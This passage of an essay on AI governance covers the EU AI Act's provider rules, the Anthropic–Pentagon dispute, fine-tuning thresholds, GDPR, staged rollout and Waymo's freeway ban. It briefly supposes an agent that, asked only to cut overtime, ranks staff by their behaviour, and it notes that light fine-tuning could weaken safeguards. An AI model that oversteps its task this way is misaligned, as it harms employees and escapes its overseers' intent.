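The head of product owns the risk because they can reduce it by delaying a launch or changing a reward signal. But they also have launch dates to meet, so a colleague without that pressure monitors the work. Auditors check whether both are doing their jobs. Banks divide risk management similarly.

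The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal analysis published on 28 October, focuses on Measure 8.1 because that part of the commitment most needs clarification, and includes a detailed checklist for it. Measure 8.2 requires the company to give the people responsible for risk enough staff, money, information and computing power. These resources matter in practice because a risk officer who cannot get computing time to test a model has to accept the product team's results. Measure 8.3 requires the company to promote a healthy risk culture.

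Commitment 8 divides responsibility for risk but not the power to make changes. It doesn't expressly let the monitoring executive veto a release, and a company could fill all four roles and still allow one engineer to edit a system prompt alone. The commitment also applies only to systemic risks, so an update that makes a chatbot flatter people might fall outside it unless the flattery amounted to large-scale manipulation. A board committee would also have had limited power over Facebook's chief executive.

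### Anthropic and the US defence department

A company can divide these powers internally and still disagree with a customer over who has the final say. The US Department of Defense began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic relaxed its usual terms for national security work but kept two prohibitions, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February, he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept such a term. Anthropic refused. On 3 March, Hegseth determined that using Claude in the department's systems created a supply chain risk, and officials then ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. This account comes from the appeals court's opinion, as described in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit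 Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

Hegseth acted under two laws, as A&O Shearman's *DoW and Anthropic showdown continues* explains, and the cases have gone in opposite directions.

| Law | Court | Ruling in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal district court, Northern California | Set the designation aside on 27 August |
| 41 U.S.C. § 4713, from a 2018 act on procurement security | D.C. Circuit Court of Appeals | Upheld the exclusion on 25 September, by two votes to one |

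The second designation remains in force, so the department and its contractors still cannot use Claude in the department's systems. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November (Krumins and Ligon, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026). On 20 November, Morse predicted that the full court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

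The judges disagreed mainly about the word "manipulate". The 2018 act covers the risk that somebody will manipulate a product so that it fails to work. The majority held that this requires no bad motive, and that the training Anthropic uses to restrict Claude is enough. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, pointed out that the act uses the word beside terms such as "sabotage". She concluded that it covers deception and subversion, not a supplier openly enforcing its terms. Frazier (2026) objects in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, while Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat.

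The majority also rejected Anthropic's free speech claim, finding that the department acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because the company supported AI regulation. The ruling concerns what the department may do when a supplier refuses, and does not require companies to accept every lawful use.

The best argument for letting the supplier set limits is that it knows the system. Anthropic knows what it tested Claude for and how Claude fails. In a public statement on 26 February, Amodei argued that frontier models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. If he is right, a military that put Claude in such weapons would be using it where the evidence for its safety does not apply, and an error could kill people. A lawful use can still be unsafe, and the law may be out of date. Amodei pointed out that US agencies can buy records of people's movements and browsing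 without a warrant, and that AI could combine these records into detailed profiles of millions of people.

A customer also has other options when a supplier refuses. Semafor's *A US judge blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic* notes that the department remained free to hire other contractors when the California court first blocked the designation under § 3252 in March. Henderson warned that the majority's reading would force the next supplier to accept the secretary's demands or be labelled a security threat. Under that reading, no company could act on what it knew about its product's limits.

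The government's best argument is that voters can remove a president and Congress can outlaw a weapon, but the public has no comparable control over Anthropic. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in court, objects to a company becoming embedded in military systems while "reserving a private veto over lawful operations". The appeal court majority likewise concluded that the president and the secretary "must determine how best to balance the competing risks". This argument does not depend on whether Anthropic's two limits are wise. Another supplier might forbid uses that most voters support, and a government that accepts one company's limits would find it harder to refuse another's.

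Claude's restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing tasks government users requested, according to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026). An Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a sensitive operation abroad, and a senior defence official wrote that this raised doubts about whether the company would make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested the episode was a misunderstanding and said it had no remote "kill switch". The court replied that the department cannot rely on systems "trapped in amber", and that the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version.

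Both arguments are strong, but they apply to different powers. Anthropic has a good claim to decide in advance which uses it will supply a system for, because it has the evidence about what the system can do safely, but a much weaker claim to change or stop a system on which soldiers already depend. A contract could separate these powers by listing the excluded uses at the start, letting the department keep the version it had tested until it accepted a new one, and requiring months of notice before either side withdrew. This would also address much of the court's concern about outdated systems, since the department could still upgrade after its own tests.

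Such a contract would not help if only a few companies could supply a good enough model and all of them refused the same use. Those companies would then be setting military policy without having been elected. But if the government could penalise every company that refused, the people who best understood a model's weaknesses could not keep it out of a use they considered unsafe. Congress could resolve part of the dispute by passing limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, because these would have public authority and would bind the department whichever supplier it chose.

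## Legal responsibility when a system is put to a new use

A contract can settle what a supplier and a customer owe each other, but it does not bind regulators or protect the people the customer uses the system on. When somebody puts a system to a new use, the law has to specify who must show that it is fit for that use. Article 25 of the EU's AI Act does this for high-risk systems by defining who counts as the provider, the party with most of the duties.

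Article 25 determines who must do the compliance work. Compensation for harm comes under other laws, such as the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software and is due to apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Under that directive, a business that substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it can be liable as if it were the manufacturer. But the directive covers only injury, damaged property and lost data, so a rejected job applicant would have to rely on other laws, such as discrimination law.

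### How a customer becomes a provider

A company that only uses a high-risk system is a deployer and has fairly light duties. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 25*, which includes the 2026 amendments, a deployer, importer, distributor or other third party becomes the provider if it does any one of three things.

| What the party does | Status of the system beforehand | Example |
|---|---|---|
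| Puts its own name or trademark on the system | High-risk | A recruitment agency sells the vendor's hiring tool under its own brand |
| Makes a substantial modification | High-risk, and still high-risk afterwards | The retailer extends the hiring tool to promotions |
| Changes the intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk | Not high-risk | A company turns a general chatbot into a filter for CVs |

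The retailer's move to promotions falls under substantial modification because the tool was already high-risk. In the rebranding case, the agency and the vendor can agree by contract that the vendor keeps the obligations. Article 25 does not mention such agreements for the other two cases.

The new provider has to carry out the conformity assessment, keep the technical documentation and register the system in an EU database. The retailer's HR department therefore has to document design choices that somebody else made, even though it bought a finished tool. Mistakes about who counts as the provider can lead to fines. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* (Endal, Vcric and colleagues, 2025) puts the maximum fine for breaking the high-risk rules at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual revenue.

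The original provider therefore has to help. It stops being the provider of "that specific AI system", which presumably leaves it responsible for the unmodified copies that other customers use. It must cooperate closely with the new provider and supply the information, technical access and other assistance needed for compliance. The amendments of 2026 added that, where relevant, this includes:

- enough technical documentation to assess whether the system complies;
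- the system's known limitations and the ways it fails;
- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation.

Before the amended text came out, CERRE had asked for guidance on which documents and what kind of access a new provider could expect. The list covers part of this, but it doesn't specify how much documentation is enough, or what happens when the most useful information is a trade secret, which Article 25 also protects. The known limitations could matter most to the retailer, which did not build the tool.

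### Ruling out high-risk use

An original provider can avoid the duty to cooperate by clearly specifying that its system is not to become a high-risk one. That wording suits a chatbot supplier better than the vendor of a hiring tool, which is already high-risk. The new provider must then meet all its duties without the original provider's help.

Article 25 does not specify how clear the restriction must be. CERRE asks where the supplier must state it and whether the supplier must also back it up with technical safeguards. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) take a strict line on a related question. They treat a system as high-risk if its supplier presents it as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. An exclusion in the terms of service is not enough if the supplier's examples or advertising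 promote those uses.

The law firm DLA Piper, in its commentary *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026), interprets this as a presumption against broadly marketed systems and notes that many suppliers advertise theirs for recruitment and other HR work. The draft guidelines are not binding, and they concern classification rather than the opt-out. Still, if a clause cannot keep a chatbot out of the high-risk category, it would be odd for that clause to end the duty to cooperate.

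The draft could also change who is responsible. Under Article 25, a customer becomes the provider by giving a new purpose to a system that was not high-risk. If the supplier's marketing had already made the chatbot high-risk, the supplier would have been its provider from the start, and a customer who used it to screen applicants might only be a deployer.

A new provider may have another way to get help when a supplier has opted out by ruling out high-risk use. Article 25(4) requires anyone who supplies a model, tool or component for a high-risk system to agree in writing with the system's provider on the necessary information and assistance. The only exemption is for free and open-source suppliers, and it does not cover general-purpose models. Article 25(4) contains no opt-out, so CERRE finds it unclear whether a supplier that has ruled out high-risk use must still provide assistance under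 it.

Written agreements may also be hard to obtain. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026), a companion to the CERRE paper, gives the example of Microsoft's Copilot, which uses OpenAI's models. A company that builds on Copilot deals with Microsoft, which may not have full information about the model. Agents add to the difficulty because they call on search engines and other web services while they run. The provider of a web service may not know that the service has become part of a high-risk system. Being free to use also does not make a service open source.

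### No duty to tell the original provider

The original provider has to cooperate when someone else becomes the provider, but it may never learn of the change. CERRE points out that the Act does not appear to directly require whoever modifies a system to notify the original provider. The new provider's entry in the EU database could reveal the change, but only if the new provider registers and the original provider checks.

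Suppose the retailer starts using the hiring tool for promotions without telling the vendor. The vendor keeps sending updates it has tested on outside applicants, and one update changes how the tool treats gaps in a person's work history. For promotions, this could penalise employees who have taken parental leave. The vendor has no reason to check for that and cannot warn the retailer, because it does not know about the new use.

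A company that realises it has become a provider will probably contact the vendor for the documentation it needs, but one that does not realise this will not, and it is also less likely to have tested the new use. CERRE asks whether suppliers should have to watch for such changes, but notes that this may be impossible for those that sell access to a model over the internet to many customers.

Vendors can partly close the gap by requiring customers, as a condition of the licence, to notify them of any new use, though this will not help when the customer does not recognise the use as new. The Commission states in its draft that it is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which could recommend a standard clause.

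### A CV filter built on a chatbot

In CERRE's clearest example of a change of purpose, the model's training and safeguards stay the same. A company licenses a general-purpose chatbot that is not on the market as a high-risk system, and builds a recruitment tool on it. The tool sends the chatbot a prepared prompt containing a job description and a batch of CVs, and the chatbot returns a ranked shortlist with reasons for each candidate. Because selecting job applicants is a high-risk use under the Act, the company becomes the provider of a high-risk system.

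This result seems right. The supplier could not have tested the filter, because it did not know the job, the applicants or the prompt. The company chose all three, and it can run tests that the supplier cannot, such as submitting the same CV under different names to see whether the ranking changes.

The company cannot avoid the rules by having a recruiter read the shortlist. The law firm Arthur Cox explains that, under the Commission's draft, human involvement does not affect whether a system is high-risk, because the Act already requires human oversight of high-risk systems. According to DLA Piper, the main test for HR software is whether it "materially influences" a decision about a person. Ranking candidates does, while putting CVs into a standard format or planning interviews may not. Splitting the filter into several smaller tools would not help either, because their combined effect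 counts under the draft.

A small difference in use can determine whether a system is high-risk. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) reports that a system that writes a job description from qualifications a human has chosen could be exempt, while one that generates the required qualifications would be high-risk. Both systems might run on the same chatbot with slightly different prompts.

Some businesses try to stay out of the high-risk category by restricting the uses of what they sell. Endal and colleagues, who work in legal compliance, describe an IT company whose platform combines several chatbots built on OpenAI's GPT-4. The company excluded high-risk uses in its policy, limited them by technical means, and concluded that it was not the provider of a high-risk system. It had also struggled to get the documentation it wanted from OpenAI. Unique AI, a Swiss company that supplies AI agents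 to banks and insurers, also excludes high-risk uses and obtained a legal opinion on its position. These are the companies' own assessments, and one of the article's authors belongs to a firm that advised the IT company. No regulator or court appears to have tested either assessment.

### When nobody decides on the new purpose

Suppose instead that the company gives the chatbot to all its staff as a general assistant. Recruiters still screen and rank applicants themselves, but they ask the chatbot to summarise CVs, and some ask it to compare candidates' skills, experience and degrees. CERRE considers it unclear whether this makes the company a provider.

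Article 25 fits less well when a recruiter pastes six CVs into a chat window to compare them. It applies when somebody modifies a system's intended purpose, which depends on what the provider has written about it. The company that built the CV filter had to decide what the filter was for, whereas the recruiter builds nothing and writes no instructions. The chatbot also never had a conformity assessment, so there is no assessed purpose to compare with the new one. An applicant may still lose the job because of how the chatbot compared the CVs, just as with the filter, and there may be no fixed prompt to test and no record of what the recruiter asked.

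The Act exempts some systems that would otherwise be high-risk, including those that perform only a preparatory task. Mayer Brown explains that directing a person to relevant data could count as preparatory, but making a specific recommendation or evaluation would not. By that test, summarising one CV might be exempt, but ranking six would not be. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, and comparing candidates' strengths comes close to profiling. Even a summary can influence the decision if it mentions a two-year gap in employment but leaves out the reason.

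CERRE warns that a low threshold would turn many organisations into providers when they had only given their staff a chatbot. It also gives the example of university teachers who use one to draft exam questions and sample answers, then mark students' work by hand against those answers. But with a high threshold, an employer could get most of the benefit of a CV filter without a provider's duties by leaving recruiters to improvise one. It might be reasonable to treat an employer as a provider once managers know that staff regularly rely on the chatbot's rankings. Until there is guidance, an employer can allow summaries, forbid ranking and scoring outside an approved tool, and keep the chat logs to check that staff comply.

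An agent can carry out a high-risk task even if no member of staff intends it to. Suppose a shop manager asks an agent with access to staff records to reduce next month's overtime. The agent compares employees' punctuality and sales, and gives the best shifts to those who score highest. The Act lists allocating work on the basis of individual behaviour as a high-risk use. But the supplier sold a general assistant, the IT department connected it to the records for other reasons, and the manager asked only about overtime.

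CERRE concludes that Article 25 is not well suited to a system whose purpose emerges from its own behaviour rather than from a decision about how to deploy it. According to Arthur Cox, the Commission's draft treats linked agents as a single system when their coordinated actions serve a high-risk purpose. This prevents a company from splitting a risky task into harmless-looking pieces, but it does not identify the provider.

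The company seems best placed to prevent the problem because it decides which records the agent can open. But the supplier knows more about how the agent tends to handle vague instructions, and could make it ask permission before evaluating individual people. If the law made the company solely responsible, the supplier would have little reason to add that safeguard.

### When modifying a model creates a new provider

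A company can also alter the model itself, usually by fine-tuning it (training it further on the company's own data). The AI Act has separate duties for providers of general-purpose models, mainly to document the model for regulators and for businesses that build on it. As Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out, the Act does not address who has to comply when somebody modifies such a model.

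The Commission filled this gap with guidelines on 18 July 2025. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* explains that, under these guidelines, somebody who modifies a model becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. A rough indicator of such a change is that the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The new provider's duties cover only the modification, so they might, for example, add details of their own training data to the original documentation.

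A company may not know how much computing the original model took. For such cases, Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* gives fallback thresholds in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic steps of computer arithmetic. The threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for other general-purpose models.

Ordinary fine-tuning comes nowhere near a third of the original computing. A common rule of thumb is

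training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

where parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model. A model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, would take about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the threshold would be 2.1 × 10²⁴. Fine-tuning it on 50,000 CVs of 1,000 tokens each would take about 2.1 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or one hundred-thousandth of the threshold.

Endal and colleagues object that a modification requiring little computation can still substantially change a model's behaviour and risks, a limitation that the EU's AI Office has acknowledged. The Anthropic experiments described earlier support the objection, since a small amount of training greatly reduced one model's misbehaviour in tests. A similarly small amount could presumably weaken a model's safeguards. Endal and colleagues also cite a 2025 analysis by Hacker and Holweg, who would count fine-tuning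 as a substantial modification but not changes such as connecting the model to a company's documents. The Commission expects only a few modifiers to become model providers under its threshold.

Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that the training threshold applies only when someone other than the original provider modifies the model. Further training by the original provider, however extensive, remains part of the same model's lifecycle.

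A high threshold is easier to defend for models than it would be for high-risk systems, because companies below it still have the duties attached to a high-risk use. The company with the CV filter did no training and still became the provider of a high-risk system. If it had also fine-tuned the chatbot on past applications, it would probably have had no extra duties as a model provider, but it would have had to show that the finished filter was accurate and fair. CERRE notes that models used in purely internal processes are exempt from the model duties, but not if the process affects people's rights, as recruitment does.

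The European Commission does not seem to have revised the test in 2026. Mayer Brown gives two dates in 2026 for the guidelines, but CMS and CERRE date them to July 2025, and the Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* mentions no later version. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission follows them when it enforces the rules, and it has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026.

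### Data collected for another purpose

Even if the right party accepts responsibility for a system, that party may not be allowed to use the data the new purpose requires. Under the purpose limitation rule in Article 5(1)(b) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, an organisation must collect personal data for specified purposes and may not process it further in a way that is incompatible with them. For example, the retailer presumably collected its attendance records to pay staff and manage absences, not to choose supervisors.

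Unless the person consents or a specific law permits the new use, Article 6(4) of the GDPR requires the organisation to consider whether the old and new purposes are compatible. It gives a non-exhaustive list of five factors. The EU's Court of Justice applied them in October 2022 in a case about Digi, a Hungarian internet and television company. After a server failure in April 2018, Digi copied the data of about a third of its private customers into a separate database for tests. It kept the copy until September 2019, when it learned that an ethical hacker had accessed the data of about 322,000 people. The Hungarian regulator fined Digi 100 million forints, roughly €250,000 at the time.

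The Court left the final assessment to the Hungarian court but indicated how the factors applied. The last column of the table shows how they apply to the retailer.

| Factor in Article 6(4) | Digi's test database | Attendance records used for promotions |
|---|---|---|
| Link between the purposes | Close, since errors in customer data could disrupt the service customers had paid for | Weaker, since paying staff does not require ranking them |
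| Context and people's expectations | Customers could expect the company to correct errors | Employees may not expect it, and cannot easily refuse their employer |
| Nature of the data | No sign that it was sensitive | Absences can reveal illness |
| Consequences for the person | No sign that the tests themselves caused harm | Could cost somebody a promotion |
| Safeguards | No sign that they were missing, but the Hungarian court had to check | Depends on the retailer, for example on whether it removes sick leave |

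The Court's reasoning favoured Digi on purpose limitation, but the Court also held that a company may not keep a copy made for tests and corrections longer than that work requires. This was a serious problem for Digi, which had kept its copy for almost a year and a half.

The same factors count against the retailer. It could ask for consent, but European data protection authorities doubt that employees can usually give it freely, because of the employer's power over them. It would be safer to tell staff about the new purpose and collect suitable data from then on, but this would delay the project by months. The GDPR's rules are looser for statistics, so the retailer may be able to use its old records, with safeguards, to study whether attendance predicts success as a supervisor. It could not use that exception to score particular employees.

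Checking the new tool for bias may require sensitive data, such as information about disability. Mayer Brown reports that the 2026 amendments let providers and deployers process such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, subject to safeguards. That permission would help the retailer test its tool, but it would not let the retailer use attendance records for promotion decisions.

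### RealPage and the law of a new market

Moving a system to a new domain can create legal problems unrelated to AI legislation. RealPage, a Texas software company, recommends rents to landlords using methods from airline revenue management. In October 2022, ProPublica reported that a main architect of the software, Jeffrey Roper, had been director of revenue management at Alaska Airlines.

An airline seat earns nothing once the plane has left, so the airline has to decide how many cheap tickets to sell early and how many seats to hold for late customers who will pay more. With one seat left, it should turn down a $100 fare today if the chance of selling the seat for $300 later is above one in three. A flat likewise earns nothing for a month it stands empty, but a landlord can sometimes earn more by accepting more vacancies. Letting 98 of 100 flats at $1,000 a month brings in $98,000, while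 letting only 95 at $1,050 brings in $99,750.

Landlords can generally do this calculation lawfully with their own figures. The US Justice Department and eight states sued RealPage in August 2024 mainly because it also used data from competing landlords. They alleged that landlords gave RealPage private information about their current rents and leases, knowing that its software would use it to recommend rents to their rivals. They argued that this was an unlawful agreement under the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, and that features of the software discouraged landlords from cutting rents. They also accused RealPage of monopolising the market for such software, of which they said it held about 80%.

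In January 2025, the department added six large landlords to the case, so the defendants included users of the software as well as its supplier. RealPage denied wrongdoing and argued that landlords were free to reject its recommendations.

The department announced a proposed settlement with RealPage on 24 November 2025, subject to a judge's approval. Under its terms, the software may not use competitors' private data when it recommends a rent. RealPage may train its models on such data only if they are at least 12 months old, and the models may not estimate local effects for any area smaller than a state. RealPage must also remove or redesign features that limited price cuts or aligned rents between competitors, and accept a court-appointed monitor. It admitted no liability and paid no fine, so the settlement does not establish whether the allegations were true.

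The settlement changed the system's inputs and constraints but not its objective. RealPage can still help a landlord earn as much as possible, though with much less information about what nearby competitors charge.

The Sherman Act already covered the technique when airlines used it. In 1992, the Justice Department sued eight airlines over a shared fare database, alleging that they had used it to signal planned prices to one another. The move to housing changed the kind of data competitors shared and who paid the resulting prices. Governments then added rules specific to housing. In 2024, San Francisco banned rent-setting software that relies on landlords' private data, and in 2025, New York State restricted the use of such algorithms.

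The AI Act does not list setting rents as a high-risk use, so a European company that adapted an airline pricing system for landlords would probably not become the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25. A review limited to the AI Act could miss the competition problem. The company would need advice from someone who knows housing and competition law before deciding which data landlords should share.

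## Limited introduction, monitoring and withdrawal in the new domain

After reviewers have approved a new use and somebody has accepted legal responsibility for it, most of the evidence still comes from the old domain. An organisation can gather evidence from the new domain by introducing the system in stages, so that early mistakes affect few people. The table shows how the retailer might do this with its promotions tool. The retailer should set the conditions before it sees any results.

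| Stage | What happens | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow run | For three months the tool ranks candidates for every vacancy, but managers choose as before and never see the rankings | No group's selection rate is more than five percentage points below the average |
| Small trial | In ten stores, managers write down their choice, then see the ranking and may change their minds | Managers can give a job-related reason for every change |
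| Wider use | 50 stores, then 200 | The trial's results hold in the new stores |
| General use | All stores | Renewal on the review date |

A shadow run, in which the system produces output that nobody acts on, does candidates no harm and shows how often the system and the managers disagree. It can't show whether managers would defer to the ranking if they saw it, or how well the candidates it ranked highest would have done as supervisors if the managers promoted other people. The trial provides some of this missing information. Because managers record their own choice before seeing the ranking, the retailer can count how often they then change their choice.

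HR, IT and the compliance officer can each stop the tool under the division of powers described earlier, but each may wait for another to do it. During the introduction, one named person should therefore be required to stop the tool under conditions agreed in advance, with a deputy for holidays.

### How many cases rule out a rare harm

A trial may produce no harm simply because it is too small. Suppose a harm has the same probability p in every case, and the cases are independent. The chance of seeing none in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound on p is the value at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

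(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. If the tool ranks 300 employees and lowers nobody's ranking because of jury service, the true rate of that error could still be as high as 3/300, or 1%. To bring the bound down to 1 in 1,000, the retailer would need 3,000 cases without an error.

Only cases where the harm could have occurred count towards n. If just six of the 300 employees had served on a jury, the formula gives a bound of about 39%, so the trial shows almost nothing about jury service. The retailer would learn more by giving the tool pairs of invented records that differ only in jury service. The rule also assumes that somebody would notice the harm.

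### Permits for particular roads and conditions

Regulators approve driverless cars for stated places and conditions, which engineers call the operational design domain. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) writes these limits into each permit. One permit lets Mercedes-Benz cars drive themselves on certain freeways and highways in daytime, at up to 40 mph, but not in heavy fog (California DMV, 2026). Nuro's permit covers two counties at any hour, at 25 to 35 mph.

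California adopted rules for deploying autonomous vehicles on 28 April 2026. The DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a manufacturer to have a permit amendment approved before it deploys cars on a new type of road, in a new area, at different hours, or at a top speed more than 15 mph higher. For most cars, the manufacturer must submit an updated safety case and complete at least 25,000 autonomous test miles throughout the intended domain. It must also certify that the cars cannot drive themselves outside that domain.

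The rule is clearer than the EU's AI Act about moving an unaltered system, because it requires approval for a new type of road even if the software stays the same. It is weaker on changes to the specification, because a new software version is not on the list of changes that need an amendment. However, the DMV can suspend a permit immediately if a manufacturer deploys undisclosed functions. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, treats every software release as an abrupt change in the insured risk.

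Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, introduced freeway driving gradually. In October 2018, it received California's first permit to test cars without a safety driver. According to Automotive Fleet's *California Approves Waymo's Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (2018), the permit already covered highways with speed limits of 65 mph. Waymo received a deployment permit in September 2021, but commercial passenger service also requires authorisation from the state's Public Utilities Commission (California DMV, 2021). In March 2024, the commission allowed Waymo to charge for driverless rides that used freeways. The company tried freeway driving with its own employees before opening it to the public in November 2025.

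These steps came before the 2026 rules, so the 25,000-mile requirement did not apply to them. A year later, Waymo offered freeway rides in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

### Why California barred Waymo from freeways

On 18 May 2026, Waymo cars drove into active construction zones on freeways. The DMV imposed restrictions, Waymo took corrective measures, and in June it recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis to address the problem. In November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. In a separate incident, another appeared to try to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic.

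California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. A DMV spokesman told KQED that the freeway service posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars had repeatedly entered zones where people were working (*'Hazard to Public Safety'*, 2026). Waymo replied that an incident on Highway 101 had caused no injuries or collisions, according to Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026). The company also paused freeway driving in its other markets, where the order did not apply, but continued to carry passengers on city streets.

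The DMV could act this narrowly because its rules let it restrict a permit by road type, area, hours or weather, with immediate effect if there is an imminent hazard. The manufacturer can request a hearing, which the department must provide within 21 days, but the restriction stays in force meanwhile. If the DMV had only been able to revoke the whole permit, it would have had to either end a city service it had not found dangerous or leave road workers at risk.

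The conditions for Waymo's return are less clear. The company must submit data showing how it has addressed the deficiencies and satisfy the department, but the rules set no numerical test. Since the measures taken after May did not prevent the November incidents, a stated test would help. Under the rule of three, 3,000 encounters with freeway closures and no incursion would suggest an incursion rate of at most 1 in 1,000. Many of these encounters could take place on closed courses or with a safety driver, if they resembled real closures enough. Counting miles would be misleading, because most freeway miles have no roadworks.

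### What the safety figures leave out

Waymo's record in cities is strong. In an analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles to the end of June 2026, Waymo found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, and 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, covering about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024, found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, 2026).

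These figures support letting the cars stay on city streets, but they provide little evidence about freeways. Waymo says its benchmarks for human drivers exclude freeways, and the IIHS data end before the public could take freeway rides. Crash rates also don't count cases where a car drives into a closed lane without hitting anyone, which is the behaviour that led to the ban.

Even in city driving, results vary by location. In Waymo's data to December 2025, its cars had 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in San Francisco but 64% fewer in Los Angeles. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that Austin was the only one of four markets in the IIHS study where Waymo's crash rate was higher than that of human drivers.

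Insurers setting a price for a new city face the same problem, because they must decide how much weight to give that city's own record. Jang analysed 648 Waymo crashes in four metropolitan areas and estimated weights from 0.12 to 0.46, with the rest given to experience elsewhere. Jang also points out that central Phoenix may resemble central Austin more than its own suburbs. A freeway can therefore be a new domain even in a city where a company has driven for years.

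The rule of three gives the amount of driving needed to determine from crash counts whether the system is safer than human drivers. The first two human rates in the table are Waymo's benchmarks for city streets, and the third is the American rate given in *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026).

| Harm | Rate for human drivers | Miles without one needed to show that a car is no worse |
|---|---|---|
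| Crash with any injury | 3.90 per million miles | About 770,000 |
| Crash with serious injury or death | 0.22 per million miles | About 14 million |
| Fatal crash | 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles | About 210 to 270 million |

California's 25,000 test miles fall far short of all three. If there were no injury crashes in those miles, the upper bound on the crash rate would be 3/25,000, or 120 per million miles, about 30 times the human rate on city streets. Test driving on that scale can expose common faults, but the safety case must cover rare ones by other means, such as simulation.

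Requiring a perfect record would also reject many good systems. Waymo's cars had 0.71 injury crashes per million miles, and a fleet that safe would have about a 42% chance of at least one injury crash in 770,000 miles. After one crash, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7, and the fleet would need about 1.2 million miles in total to pass. A freeway comparison would also need human crash rates from freeways, where people drive faster but do not meet cross traffic.

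### Monitoring use as well as accuracy

Once a system is in general use, most operators monitor its accuracy or its inputs. Afdideh and colleagues tested an alarm that compares new patients' data with data from the hospital where a sepsis model was developed. At its preset threshold, the alarm raised no false alarms on patients from the same hospital, but it needed batches of about 500 patients to detect every shift to a different hospital. A ward that admits 20 patients a day would need 25 days to collect a batch that size. The software also runs a separate alarm for the model already in use, because that model may be failing even when a new version passes its tests.

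This kind of alarm checks only the inputs. If the hospital started using the sepsis score to decide who gets an intensive care bed, the patients' data could look the same as before, and the alarm would not go off.

Erpenbach argued in *Board Oversight of AI* (Oxford Business Law Blog, July 2026) that a system's practical role can change while its approval stays in place. People may defer to a tool meant to support their decisions until its output effectively becomes the decision. Staff may start using a document summariser to rank or screen documents, which carries different legal risks. Erpenbach proposes a "functional continuity review", a periodic check that a system still shapes the same decision, with the same risk, as when it was approved.

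The post has no data on how often roles change in this way, but an organisation can collect its own. Suppose the retailer's managers depart from the tool's ranking in 30% of cases in the first month and 2% a year later. Either the tool has improved or the managers have stopped thinking for themselves. The retailer could find out which by hiding the ranking in a random tenth of cases. If managers then chose the tool's top-ranked option only 70% of the time, the ranking would be determining many of their decisions. The retailer should also log which departments open the tool, which records it can read and where its scores go.

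A system's users may include other software. In CERRE's hospital example, a vendor improves a surgical risk score, and the alarm system that relies on it may perform worse as a result. CERRE adds a fourth system, which helps allocate beds and plan discharges based partly on the alarm system's estimates. An error in the risk score can therefore affect the alarm system and, through it, a decision to discharge a patient.

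Suppose the alarm system uses looser settings for patients who score below 20. A group of elderly patients scored 23 before the update and now score 18. The new score may be a better estimate of their surgical risk, but their alarms are now less sensitive, and nobody has tested whether that is safe.

To catch this, the hospital needs a list of which systems use which outputs, and advance notice of updates, including those a regulator has already approved as part of a plan. It can then run data from past patients through all four systems with the old and new scores, and examine every case in which an alarm setting or a discharge recommendation changes. It also needs a contractual right, if it finds a problem, to keep the old score until the other vendors have adjusted their products.

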